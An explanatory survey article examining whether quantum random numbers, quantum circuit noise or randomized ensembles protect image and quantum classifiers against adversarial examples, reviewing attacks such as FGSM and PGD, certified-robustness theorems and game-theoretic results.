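# Whether quantum randomness can defend machine-learning models against adversarial attacks

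## Adversarial examples, random numbers and quantum noise

Machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories can make serious errors when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed hundreds of models with defences against adversarial examples. Some of these defences add randomness so that the attacker cannot know exactly which computation an input will go through. Quantum devices can supply random numbers to an ordinary model. Models that run on quantum computers are subject to physical noise, which some researchers think protects them. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of randomness defends a model, and whether it does so any better than the randomness an ordinary chip can produce.

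### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each number that makes up the picture by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The panda looks the same to a person. But the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

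Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the way small changes add up. Much of what a neural network computes is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a score sums 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the result may look like noise, but every change raises the score, by a total of 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

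That difference matters for any defence that relies on noise, and the same authors ran into it early. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training. When they added random noise to the training images instead, the figure was 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another, so the noise did next to nothing. Training on adversarial examples themselves, which researchers call adversarial training, brought it down to 17.9%. (This concerns noise during training only. Noise at the moment of classification is a separate matter.)

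An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, so every test fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If a classifier A labels an input x correctly, then x′ is an adversarial example when A(x′) differs from A(x) and the distance between x and x′ is at most the budget ε. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Some tests use ordinary straight-line distance instead, written ℓ2, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to.

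Most attacks find x′ by following a gradient. During training, a loss function L measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full permitted size in that direction:

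x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original input, the attacker moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. With α for the size of a step and Π for this moving back, the rule is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. However, a defence can hide the useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. A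 model with gradient masking may do well against PGD and still be easy to fool by other means.

Defences are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and reached 87.3% clean accuracy. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. A model's measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. A certified radius is a stronger claim, because it is a distance within which a mathematical proof rules out any perturbation that changes the label.

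Those figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, and 75.28% robust accuracy under a standard set of four attacks at a budget of 8/255. A quantum defence would have to compete with defended models like this one, which rely on adversarial training and need no randomness when they classify an input.

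Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A common black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the target. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a white-box attack with seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with only ordinary training, barely below the network's accuracy on clean images. The demanding test for a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack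 around it.

### Where random numbers come from

A randomised defence can get its random numbers from four kinds of source. The cheapest is an ordinary pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which makes experiments easy to repeat. Designers of ordinary PRNGs aim for speed and good statistics rather than secrecy, so somebody who collects enough of the output can often work out the rest.

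A cryptographically secure PRNG is also a deterministic algorithm, but it is designed so that, without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, express this as a security strength of s bits. An attacker who can perform 2ʷ computations has roughly a 2ʷ⁻ˢ chance of breaking the generator. For a generator built on the cipher AES-128, an attacker who performs 2⁹⁶ encryptions succeeds with a probability of about one in four billion.

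Classical hardware generators use physical disturbances in electronics, such as thermal noise or the slightly irregular timing of ring oscillators (loops of logic gates that keep switching). A quantum random number generator (QRNG) measures a quantum process, for instance by recording which of two detectors a photon reaches after a beam splitter. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) treats QRNGs as a subclass of physical generators.

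The raw bits from such a measurement can contain patterns, because a detector may respond slightly more often than its partner or need time to recover after each photon. Before use, a QRNG therefore passes them through a second stage, the randomness extractor, which compresses them into a shorter string that is very nearly uniform. The length of this string depends on the min-entropy of the raw bits, a worst-case measure of unpredictability. A string has m bits of min-entropy if the best possible guess at it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Suppose a device produces a million independent bits, 51% of them ones, and nobody has any other information about them. Each bit carries −log₂(0.51), or about 0.971 bits, of min-entropy. ETSI's formula for one common type of extractor gives about 971,300 output bits if their distance from perfect randomness is to be at most 2⁻⁶⁴. That type of extractor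 also needs a short random seed, which must be independent of the raw data.

Secure PRNGs and physical entropy sources are unpredictable in different senses. A secure PRNG's internal state fully determines its output, which is unpredictable only to someone who lacks that state and has limited computing power. Barker and colleagues point out that computing power does not help anyone predict the future output of a physical source, because the variability is in the process itself. An attacker who learns a PRNG's state can compute all its output until it is reseeded, while an attacker who learns the state of a physical source can predict a few bits at most. Barker and colleagues compare the physical source to dice, where knowing which faces are showing now does not help predict the next roll.

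In practice, a physical source usually seeds a fast algorithm. ETSI puts QRNG output at up to hundreds of megabits per second, still slower than a classical source combined with a PRNG, and expects that heavy users may need hybrids of QRNG and PRNG. A defence advertised as using quantum randomness may therefore be using pseudorandom numbers generated from a quantum seed. ETSI also notes that some uses do not require unpredictability. A numerical simulation, for example, can use a completely predictable source as long as its output has good statistical properties. Much of the later argument depends on whether defending a model is like running a simulation in this respect, or whether it requires unpredictability, as keeping a secret does.

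Standards bodies differ over what is special about quantum random number generators. *Quantum noise random number generator architecture*, a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, contrasts the causal nature of classical physics with the inherent probability in quantum physics, and describes the latter as particularly suited to noise sources whose entropy can be estimated from theory. By contrast, *Quantum Random Number Generators*, from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, states that these devices are not necessarily superior to conventional physical generators, and that it is "certainly untrue" to call them secure simply because they rest on natural laws. The two positions are compatible, because a good theory of the source makes its entropy easier to estimate, but the security of a real device also depends on its electronics,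 shielding and post-processing.

### Quantum classifiers and depolarising noise

A quantum classifier does the same job as an ordinary one but computes with qubits. A qubit can be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of two states, and measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise*, describe a typical design in three steps.

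The first is encoding. In amplitude encoding, the program rescales the input numbers and writes them into the amplitudes (the α and β above) of a set of qubits. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, enough for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. The encoded state then passes through a circuit, a sequence of operations that includes rotations through adjustable angles. An ordinary computer tunes these angles during training, as it would tune the weights of a neural network. Finally, the device measures some of the qubits. The designer decides in advance which results count towards which label.

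Each run and measurement of the circuit, called a shot, gives only one result. The operator therefore repeats the procedure many times, estimates the probability of each label from the counts, and picks the most frequent label. If the true probability of a label is 0.6, an estimate from 1,000 shots will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of it, and one from 100,000 shots within about 0.15.

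Quantum classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Razavi-Far and colleagues document. The FGSM and PGD attacks work on them almost unchanged, because an attacker can calculate the necessary gradients from the circuit. Winderl and colleagues assume that the attacker alters the classical data before it is encoded in a quantum state, which they consider the most realistic scenario. An attacker might instead disturb the quantum state itself, in which case a limit on the perturbation can't be expressed in pixel values.

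For quantum states the usual budget is a trace distance. Physicists describe a state, including a noisy one, by a matrix ρ, and the trace distance between two states ρ and σ is

τ(ρ, σ) = ½ Tr|ρ − σ|

The trace distance τ between two quantum states runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. The probability of any measurement result differs between the two states by at most τ. If a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.65, an attacker who can move the state by a trace distance of at most 0.1 cannot push that probability below 0.55, so the label stays the same. At a distance of 0.2, the probability could fall to 0.45, and the attacker might succeed.

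Today's quantum hardware is noisy. Razavi-Far and colleagues give typical qubit error rates between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, against less than one in a trillion for classical systems. The standard simple model of this is depolarising noise, which replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone:

N(ρ) = p · I/D + (1 − p) · ρ

Here I/D is the completely random state, in which every measurement result is equally likely, and D is the dimension of the system (2 for one qubit, 4 for two). In *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) start from the intuition that this kind of noise scrambles the attacker's changes to the input. The formula partly supports this, since the noise multiplies the trace distance between the original and altered states by 1 − p. This does not necessarily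 help the defender, because the noise also acts on the evidence for the correct label.

Papers define p differently, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Du and colleagues use the definition above. In Winderl and colleagues' single-qubit formula, p is the probability that one of three specific errors occurs, and a value of 0.3 there corresponds to 0.4 here.

Depolarising noise also shows that noise and unpredictability are different. ETSI considers an idealised QRNG that prepares a qubit so that 0 and 1 are equally likely. Depolarising noise in the preparation leaves the odds at exactly 50:50, so no statistical test of the output would reveal it. But somebody who controlled the source of the noise could guess the output better than chance. By ETSI's formula, at a noise level p of 0.1, each bit has only about 0.48 bits of min-entropy relative to that person, who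 could guess it about 72% of the time. If the measurement is equally noisy, the min-entropy falls to zero once p reaches about 0.29. ETSI presents this as a worst case, and real noise need not be so damaging. Depolarising noise is still a liability in a random number generator, even though Du and colleagues want to use it to defend models against adversarial attacks.

### Three meanings of "quantum randomness"

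Writers in this debate use the phrase "quantum randomness" for three things that behave quite differently under attack.

"Quantum randomness" sometimes means random numbers that come from a quantum device and are used by an ordinary model. The numbers might determine what noise to add to an image, or which of several models should process it. They are stored as ordinary bits, so the output of a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) could replace them without any other change to the system. The only possible advantage of the quantum device is that its bits may be harder for an attacker to predict.

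Noise inside a quantum circuit physically disturbs the computation but does not supply random numbers. Results may vary from shot to shot, but for a given p, depolarising noise changes the label probabilities by a fixed amount that anyone who knows the circuit can calculate. An attacker can therefore plan around the noise without predicting what happens in a particular shot.

Measurement outcomes are also random, even in a noiseless circuit, because quantum mechanics only fixes their probabilities. This randomness makes the estimated label probabilities fluctuate, but the fluctuations shrink as the number of shots grows. Winderl and colleagues removed them by simulating their circuits on an ordinary computer and calculating the exact probabilities, so whatever they observed must come from the circuit noise alone. On real hardware both effects are present, and an experimenter who uses few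 shots can easily mistake one for the other.

Du and colleagues argue that depolarising noise inside a quantum classifier protects it from adversarial attacks, and they derive a guarantee that improves as the noise increases. Others argue that a model is harder to attack if its behaviour changes unpredictably from one query to the next, and that quantum devices are the best source of that unpredictability. A third group attributes the protection to averaging, arguing that a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input resists small changes whatever the source of the noise. Sceptics respond that randomised defences tend to fail once the attacker adapts, for example by optimising the attack over the average of many random draws.

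## The view that noise inside a quantum classifier protects it

The intuition of Du and colleagues is that noise scrambles an attacker's changes. The noise also weakens the useful signal, but a classifier can tolerate that because it only has to rank the labels correctly and does not need their exact probabilities. If this reasoning holds, a defender can use the noise level and the scores on the original input to calculate how large a change the classifier will withstand, whatever method the attacker uses.

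The theorem behind this view uses differential privacy, an idea from data protection. An algorithm is differentially private if a small change to its input barely changes the probability of any output. If one person's record is removed from a database, for example, it is hard to tell from the output whether the record was ever there. The same property helps against adversarial examples, because a small change to the input can then flip the label only if the decision was already close.

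### From noise to a guarantee

Suppose a noiseless classifier with K labels gives a certain label the probability y. A completely random state would give every label the same chance, 1/K, so under depolarising noise of strength p the probability becomes

ỹ = p/K + (1 − p) · y

With two labels and p = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. The gap shrinks, but the higher score stays higher for every p below 1, so the noise does not change the label. The position of the noise in the circuit does not matter either. Several noisy layers act like a single layer with p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so twenty layers with 1% noise each act like one layer with p ≈ 0.18.

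The next step is to show that the noisy classifier is private. *Bridging Quantum Computing and Differential Privacy*, a 2024 survey, credits Zhou and Ying with the first definition of quantum differential privacy, and Du and colleagues use one of Zhou and Ying's results. A circuit has ε-quantum differential privacy at distance τ if, for any two input states within trace distance τ of each other, the probability of any measurement result differs by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε measures privacy and τ is the perturbation budget. Recent work such as *Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Differential Privacy* (2026) still defines neighbouring inputs by trace distance.

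Noise produces this kind of privacy because it puts a floor under every score. A noiseless classifier might give a label a probability of zero for one input and slightly more than zero for its neighbour, and the ratio between the two would then be infinite. With depolarising noise and two labels, no score can be lower than p/2. An attacker who moves the state by τ can raise a noiseless score by at most τ, and a noisy one by at most (1 − p)τ. Measured against the floor of p/2, the score can grow by a factor of at most

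e^ε = 1 + 2(1 − p)τ/p

The general formula is ε = ln(1 + M(1 − p)τ/p), where M is the dimension of the measurement. If the device reads out a single qubit, M is 2. More noise gives a smaller ε and so stronger privacy.

The guarantee follows quickly. At worst, an attack within distance τ divides the top score by e^ε and multiplies the runner-up by e^ε. The label therefore cannot change if, before the attack,

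ỹ(top) > e^(2ε) · ỹ(runner-up)

This condition does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the model and the noise. Most defences do not cover such an attacker.

The noisy classifier needs more shots, because the noise multiplies the gap between the scores by 1 − p. The number of shots needed to detect the gap grows as 1/(1 − p)², so it is four times as large at p = 0.5 and a hundred times as large at p = 0.9. The number of shots does not depend on the number of qubits. In the published version of their paper, Du and colleagues also prove that the noisy classifier's accuracy approaches that of the noiseless one as the number of shots grows.

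### The iris simulations

Du and colleagues illustrated the theorem on Iris, a dataset of measurements from three flower species. They kept two species that are easy to separate, which left 60 flowers for training and 40 for testing, and simulated a two-qubit classifier. After training without noise, the classifier reached 100% accuracy on both sets. They then added depolarising noise during classification and attacked the inputs with a repeated version of FGSM.

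The limit on the attack was a straight-line distance between data points, whereas the theorem uses trace distance. With amplitude encoding, if two rescaled inputs are a distance l apart, the trace distance between their quantum states is l√(1 − l²/4), which is never more than l. A guarantee up to a trace distance of 0.02 therefore also covers changes of up to 0.02 to the rescaled data.

The main results concern a single test flower. Without noise or an attack, its correct label has a score of 58.92%.

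| Noise p | Budget τ | Correct label's score before attack | Ratio of the two scores | Ratio required by the theorem | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 54.46% | 1.20 | 1.08 | 52.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 58.04% | 1.38 | 1.85 | 57.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 54.46% | 1.20 | 1.96 | 49.42% |

At p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the theorem guarantees that the attack cannot change the label, and it did not. With less noise and the same attack budget, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the label still did not change. This is possible because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. At ten times the budget, there is no guarantee, and the attack changed the label.

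The paper gives ε as 1.04, 1.36 and 1.4 in the three settings, but these are values of e^ε. The required ratios in the table are the squares of these values, so the error doesn't affect the conclusions. In the first row, where p = 0.5, a trace distance of 0.02 allows the score to fall by at most one percentage point, but it fell by 1.5. The simulated attack seems to have exceeded its budget, though the label did not change.

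When the first setting was repeated with a limited number of shots, the attacked flower's estimated score with 50 shots was 44.32%, which gives the wrong label. With 500 and 5,000 shots, the estimates were 55.80% and 53.88%, and the label was right. This is expected from chance, because the exact score after the attack is about three points above 50%, while an estimate is typically off by seven points with 50 shots and by 0.7 points with 5,000.

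Du and colleagues also measured accuracy on the whole test set, using 300 shots and much larger attack budgets. At a budget of 0.4, the noiseless classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while the classifiers with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8 still classified some flowers correctly. At 0.5, only the classifier with p = 0.8 did. They take this as evidence that noise improves robustness. But noise cannot change the ranking of the exact scores, so the difference must come either from the limited number of shots or from the attack working less well on a noisy model.

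The limited number of shots could produce much of the effect. Suppose an attack has pushed the correct label's noiseless score down to 40%. At p = 0.8 the noisy score is 48%, and an estimate from 300 shots will exceed 50% about a quarter of the time. Without noise, that would almost never happen. Some of the correct answers at p = 0.8 may therefore be correct by chance.

The published version adds a larger simulation, with 20 features and ten qubits, in which the classifier's accuracy without noise was above 98%. For three test inputs, it plots how the distance in the theorem grows with the noise. The evidence from actual attacks therefore comes mainly from a small, easy dataset, and the case for the defence depends on the theorem.

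### The advantages that Du and colleagues claim

They claim as an advantage that the privacy parameter ε does not depend on the details of the model. They compare their result with a classical defence that adds random noise to one layer of a neural network. The classical guarantee depends on the layer's sensitivity, meaning how far its output can move for a given change to the input. This is very hard to calculate for most networks, but they can calculate it for polynomial kernels, a simple family of classifiers. There, the classical guarantee shrinks in proportion to the degree of the polynomial, while the quantum formula does not include the degree.

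This comparison favors the quantum method less than it seems to. The sensitivity term arises because the noise enters partway through the network, and classical methods that add noise to the input don't have this term. The quantum guarantee also depends indirectly on the model, because it requires a large enough gap between the model's scores.

Du and colleagues also claim that for two labels the guarantee does not weaken as inputs get larger, although earlier theoretical work had suggested that quantum classifiers become easier to fool as the number of dimensions grows. They attribute the difference to the condition on the scores, which restricts their guarantee to inputs that the classifier separates clearly enough. Their formula also assumes that the device reads out a single qubit. In another common design, the quantum kernel classifier, the measurement covers all the qubits, and M becomes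 the dimension of the whole system. With ten qubits, p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the top score would have to be about 460 times the runner-up.

The most attractive claim is that the defence uses noise the hardware already has. Engineers might even be able to skip error correction, although Du and colleagues add the condition that no other kinds of noise are present, which real devices don't meet. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) reports a trend similar to the theory's and attributes deviations from it to bit-flip and phase-flip errors. The kind of noise can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022), West, Erfani and colleagues simulated a 200-layer classifier for handwritten digits. Depolarising noise made no difference to its accuracy, but amplitude damping, in which qubits lose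 energy, severely reduced it.

The argument has been influential. The review *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that depolarising noise can make quantum classifiers "naturally resilient to adversaries", while Razavi-Far and colleagues caution that too much noise may degrade performance. Some newer designs combine quantum and classical noise. *QUPID* (2026) does so in a model that detects anomalies in electricity grids, and derives a guarantee from the combination.

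*Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* (2026) examines how much quantum noise such a combination should contain, testing levels from 0.05 to 0.4 on three image datasets under FGSM attacks. Accuracy was highest between 0.05 and 0.15, and heavier noise obscured the data. According to the paper, quantum noise helps because the designer can then add less classical noise for the same level of privacy. This is a reason to prefer quantum noise to classical noise, but it does not show that a noisy classifier is more robust than a noiseless one.

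### Random rotations

Depolarising noise is not the only candidate. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, rotate each input qubit by a random angle before the classifier runs. Their proof follows the same route through differential privacy. If B is the ratio of the two scores after the rotations, the label is safe within a trace distance of

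τ < (√B − 1) · tⁿ

where n is the number of qubits and t is a lower limit on the size of the rotations (more precisely, on the tangent of the angle).

The factor tⁿ makes this guarantee very weak in practice. The guarantee also requires the rotations to leave the original label unchanged, which the paper proves only when the top score is above (1 + h)ⁿ/2, where h is another measure of the size of the rotations. No score can exceed 1, so h has to stay below about 0.26 for three qubits and 0.072 for ten. If t is no larger than h, then tⁿ is at most about 0.018 for three qubits and less than 10⁻¹¹ for ten.

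The experiment does not test the guarantee. Huang and colleagues simulated a three-qubit classifier with noise modelled on an IBM device and drew the rotation angles from ranges that start at zero, which makes both t and the guaranteed distance zero. They report that the rotations had little effect on accuracy, but they did not attack the classifier.

Despite the paper's title, the random angles come from an ordinary computer. The noise is quantum only in that it acts on qubits, and the argument does not involve a quantum random number generator.

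### A guarantee that needs no added noise

Another way to describe differential privacy, as *Quantum Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, is that an observer cannot reliably tell from an algorithm's output which of two similar inputs it received. In *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) directly analyze how well two inputs can be told apart and obtain a stronger result.

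Suppose someone receives a quantum state and must decide whether it is the original input or the attacker's altered version. They can err by raising a false alarm about the original or by missing the altered version. Any classifier can serve as such a test if the correct label counts as "original" and any other label counts as "altered". A classifier that gives the original its correct label with probability 0.9 has a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

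Quantum theory limits how well any measurement can do this task. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1, one can calculate the lowest miss rate that any measurement can achieve. If that rate is above one half, the classifier must also mistake the altered state for the original more than half the time, so it still gives the correct label.

Weber and colleagues prove that this condition is tight for two labels. Whenever it fails, some classifier has the same score on the original input but mislabels the altered one, so a stronger guarantee requires more information about the model.

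The simplest example uses one qubit, whose noiseless states correspond to points on the surface of a sphere. If the score is 0.9, every state within about 53° of the original is safe. A state 60° away is not safe, because the best measurement misses it only 44% of the time. The classifier in the example misclassifies that state. To apply the method on hardware, an operator estimates the score from many shots and subtracts a safety margin, which is about 0.06 for 1,000 shots and 99.9% confidence.

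None of this requires added noise. An ordinary neural network usually gives the same output every time, so it needs added randomness before a guarantee can be based on probabilities. A quantum classifier already has probabilities because its measurements are random. Du and colleagues' formula, by contrast, gives a guaranteed distance of zero when p is zero.

Weber and colleagues give a simple bound for all states, under which the label is safe within a trace distance of half the gap between the top two scores. For the iris flower in the table, the noiseless classifier's scores are 58.92% and 41.08%, so that distance is 0.089. Du and colleagues' theorem guarantees 0.010 for the same flower at p = 0.1, 0.047 at p = 0.5 and 0.081 at p = 0.9. Their guarantee for this flower grows with noise and approaches 0.089 as p approaches 1, but it always stays below what can be proved without noise.

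Weber and colleagues say that depolarising noise can enhance their own guarantee. Their formula gives a larger safe distance for a higher noise level p if the score after the noise stays the same. But for any given classifier, more noise also lowers the top score. With the simple bound, the two effects cancel exactly, so the iris flower's safe distance is 0.089 at every noise level.

### The claim that quantum models use different features

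West and colleagues also argue that quantum classifiers resist some attacks. In their view, quantum models learn to rely on different features of the data than ordinary networks do, so an attack designed for an ordinary network fails against them. This explanation does not depend on noise or randomness.

They trained quantum classifiers with ten or twelve qubits on four sets of images: handwritten digits, clothing, ships and trucks, and faces. For comparison, they trained two ordinary networks, a small convolutional network and ResNet18. Then they built adversarial examples for one model and tried them on the others, 250 images at a time. Examples built for the convolutional network also fooled ResNet18, but the 200-layer quantum classifier stayed reasonably accurate even under strong attacks. Examples built for the quantum classifier fooled the ordinary networks as well.

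The perturbations for the ordinary networks were fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person, while those for the quantum classifier often made changes a person could recognize, such as filling the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers or adding sleeves to a T-shirt. West and colleagues conclude that the quantum models had learned more meaningful features.

They suggest using the difference to detect attacks, by raising an alarm whenever a quantum model and an ordinary model disagree about an image. In a test on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures of clothing, one pair of models caught 736 of the attacks but raised 227 false alarms. They attribute the errors to the quantum model's relatively low accuracy on clean images.

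The main experiments were simulations without noise, so circuit noise was not what protected the quantum classifier. The protection also disappeared when the attacker targeted the quantum model directly. The model's accuracy fell quickly, and the same adversarial examples also fooled a deeper quantum classifier with 500 layers.

West and Erfani (2023) make a stronger claim in *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack*. They write that the features of generic quantum models are inaccessible to classical computers, and therefore invisible to an attacker who has only classical computers. That cannot be true of the models in the experiment, because the researchers simulated them on classical computers and used those simulations to build successful attacks. It might become true of quantum models too large to simulate. Even then, the protection would depend on the attacker having no quantum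 computer and no useful way to attack the model through its answers alone.

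## The view that an unpredictable model is harder to attack

An attacker who knows everything about a deterministic model can calculate how it will respond to any altered input. If the model makes a random choice for each input, the attacker can calculate only the probability of each response, and must settle on a perturbation before the model makes its choice. The model may then make a different choice from the one the perturbation was designed for. The defender can therefore publish the model's entire design, as long as nobody can predict the individual choices.

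### The hidden coin

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both label an input correctly. Within the budget, one perturbation fools A and another fools B, but none fools both. A defender who always uses the same classifier has a robust accuracy of 0% on this input. If the defender instead chooses between them with a fair coin flip for each query and keeps the result hidden, either perturbation fails half the time, so robust accuracy rises to 50%. With ten classifiers, no two of which can be fooled by the same perturbation, it would be 90%.

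The gain vanishes if one perturbation fools both classifiers, or if the attacker sees the result of the coin flip before choosing an attack. It is also of little use against someone who can keep trying and needs only one success, such as a person uploading altered copies of a banned picture to a content filter. The coin flip is most useful when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, for example when someone presents a forged document at a border.

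Similar models often share weaknesses. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial examples built using an independently trained copy did more than half the damage of a direct attack. Choosing between two such copies by coin flip would therefore protect much less than the ideal example suggests.

### Attack and defence as a game

Several researchers have modelled defence by hidden randomness as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a perturbation for each input, and the error rate is the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. It is pure if neither player randomises and mixed if at least one does.

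In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that one version of this game has no pure equilibrium. Their task has two labels, either of which can occur anywhere in the input space. The attacker does not randomise, and is penalised either for each input it alters or for the size of its changes. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any input unaltered, and a pure equilibrium can exist.

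Under the same conditions, they prove that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any given deterministic one. The defender works out the best attack on the original classifier, finds a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack, and picks one of the two at random, favoring the original. In a small illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. The mixture makes six of the eight attacks work only half the time and adds three new ones that also work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks. The theorem guarantees a lower score for the attacker, meaning the error rate minus the penalty, which is not quite the same as higher robust accuracy.

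They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. Their mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples for the first, the other 20%. Under 100 steps of PGD aimed at the average of the two networks, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture's robust accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 80% instead of 83%. However, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) designed an attack for such mixtures and found them more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

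Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. In their example, all inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and are labelled blue, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these are labelled red. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs left of −½ red and the rest blue, and the other labels inputs right of ½ red and the rest blue. Each classifier labels 75% of inputs correctly without an attack and none correctly under attack.

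Choosing between the two classifiers with a hidden fair coin raises robust accuracy to 25%. The attacker must move each blue input either left or right, and either move works only half the time. The coin doesn't help with the red inputs, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. If the attacker always moved the blue inputs to the right, the defender could always use the first classifier and reach 50%. The attacker therefore needs a coin as well, and once both players flip coins, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

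Meunier and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of labels. They assume that the loss is bounded and meets a continuity condition, which the error rate of a two-label neural network satisfies if its activation functions are continuous. The lowest error rate that a randomising defender can guarantee then equals the highest that an attacker can force without knowing which classifier to expect. A defender who plays the best mixture therefore loses nothing by publishing it, as long as the individual draws stay hidden. In general, the players can get as close to an equilibrium as they like, but an exact equilibrium requires further conditions, which hold, for example, when the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers.

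The theorem does not establish whether the best mixture is better than the best deterministic classifier, or by how much. Meunier and colleagues report that their mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than 1% on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly when a mixture helps. Their attacker knows the whole model but not the random draws, and they count the average error rate, so an attacker who needs only one success in many tries is outside their analysis. For each input they define a "matching penny gap", named after the game of matching pennies. It is the probability of drawing a classifier that some perturbation would fool,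 minus the highest probability of success that any single perturbation can reach. In the hidden-coin example, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. They then prove that

error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average gap

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. Suppose two networks have robust accuracies of 50% and 40%. Their average is 45%, so a mixture that picks between them with a fair coin needs an average gap of more than five percentage points to beat the better network. Each input in the hidden-coin situation contributes a gap of ½, so more than 10% of inputs must be in that situation. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) derives related conditions for mixtures of finitely many classifiers.

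Even if a mixture is more robust than each of its members, however, the defender might do as well by combining them deterministically. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, when there are two labels, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier assigns a particular label whenever the randomised classifier's probability of giving that label exceeds a fixed threshold, and at least one threshold achieves this robustness.

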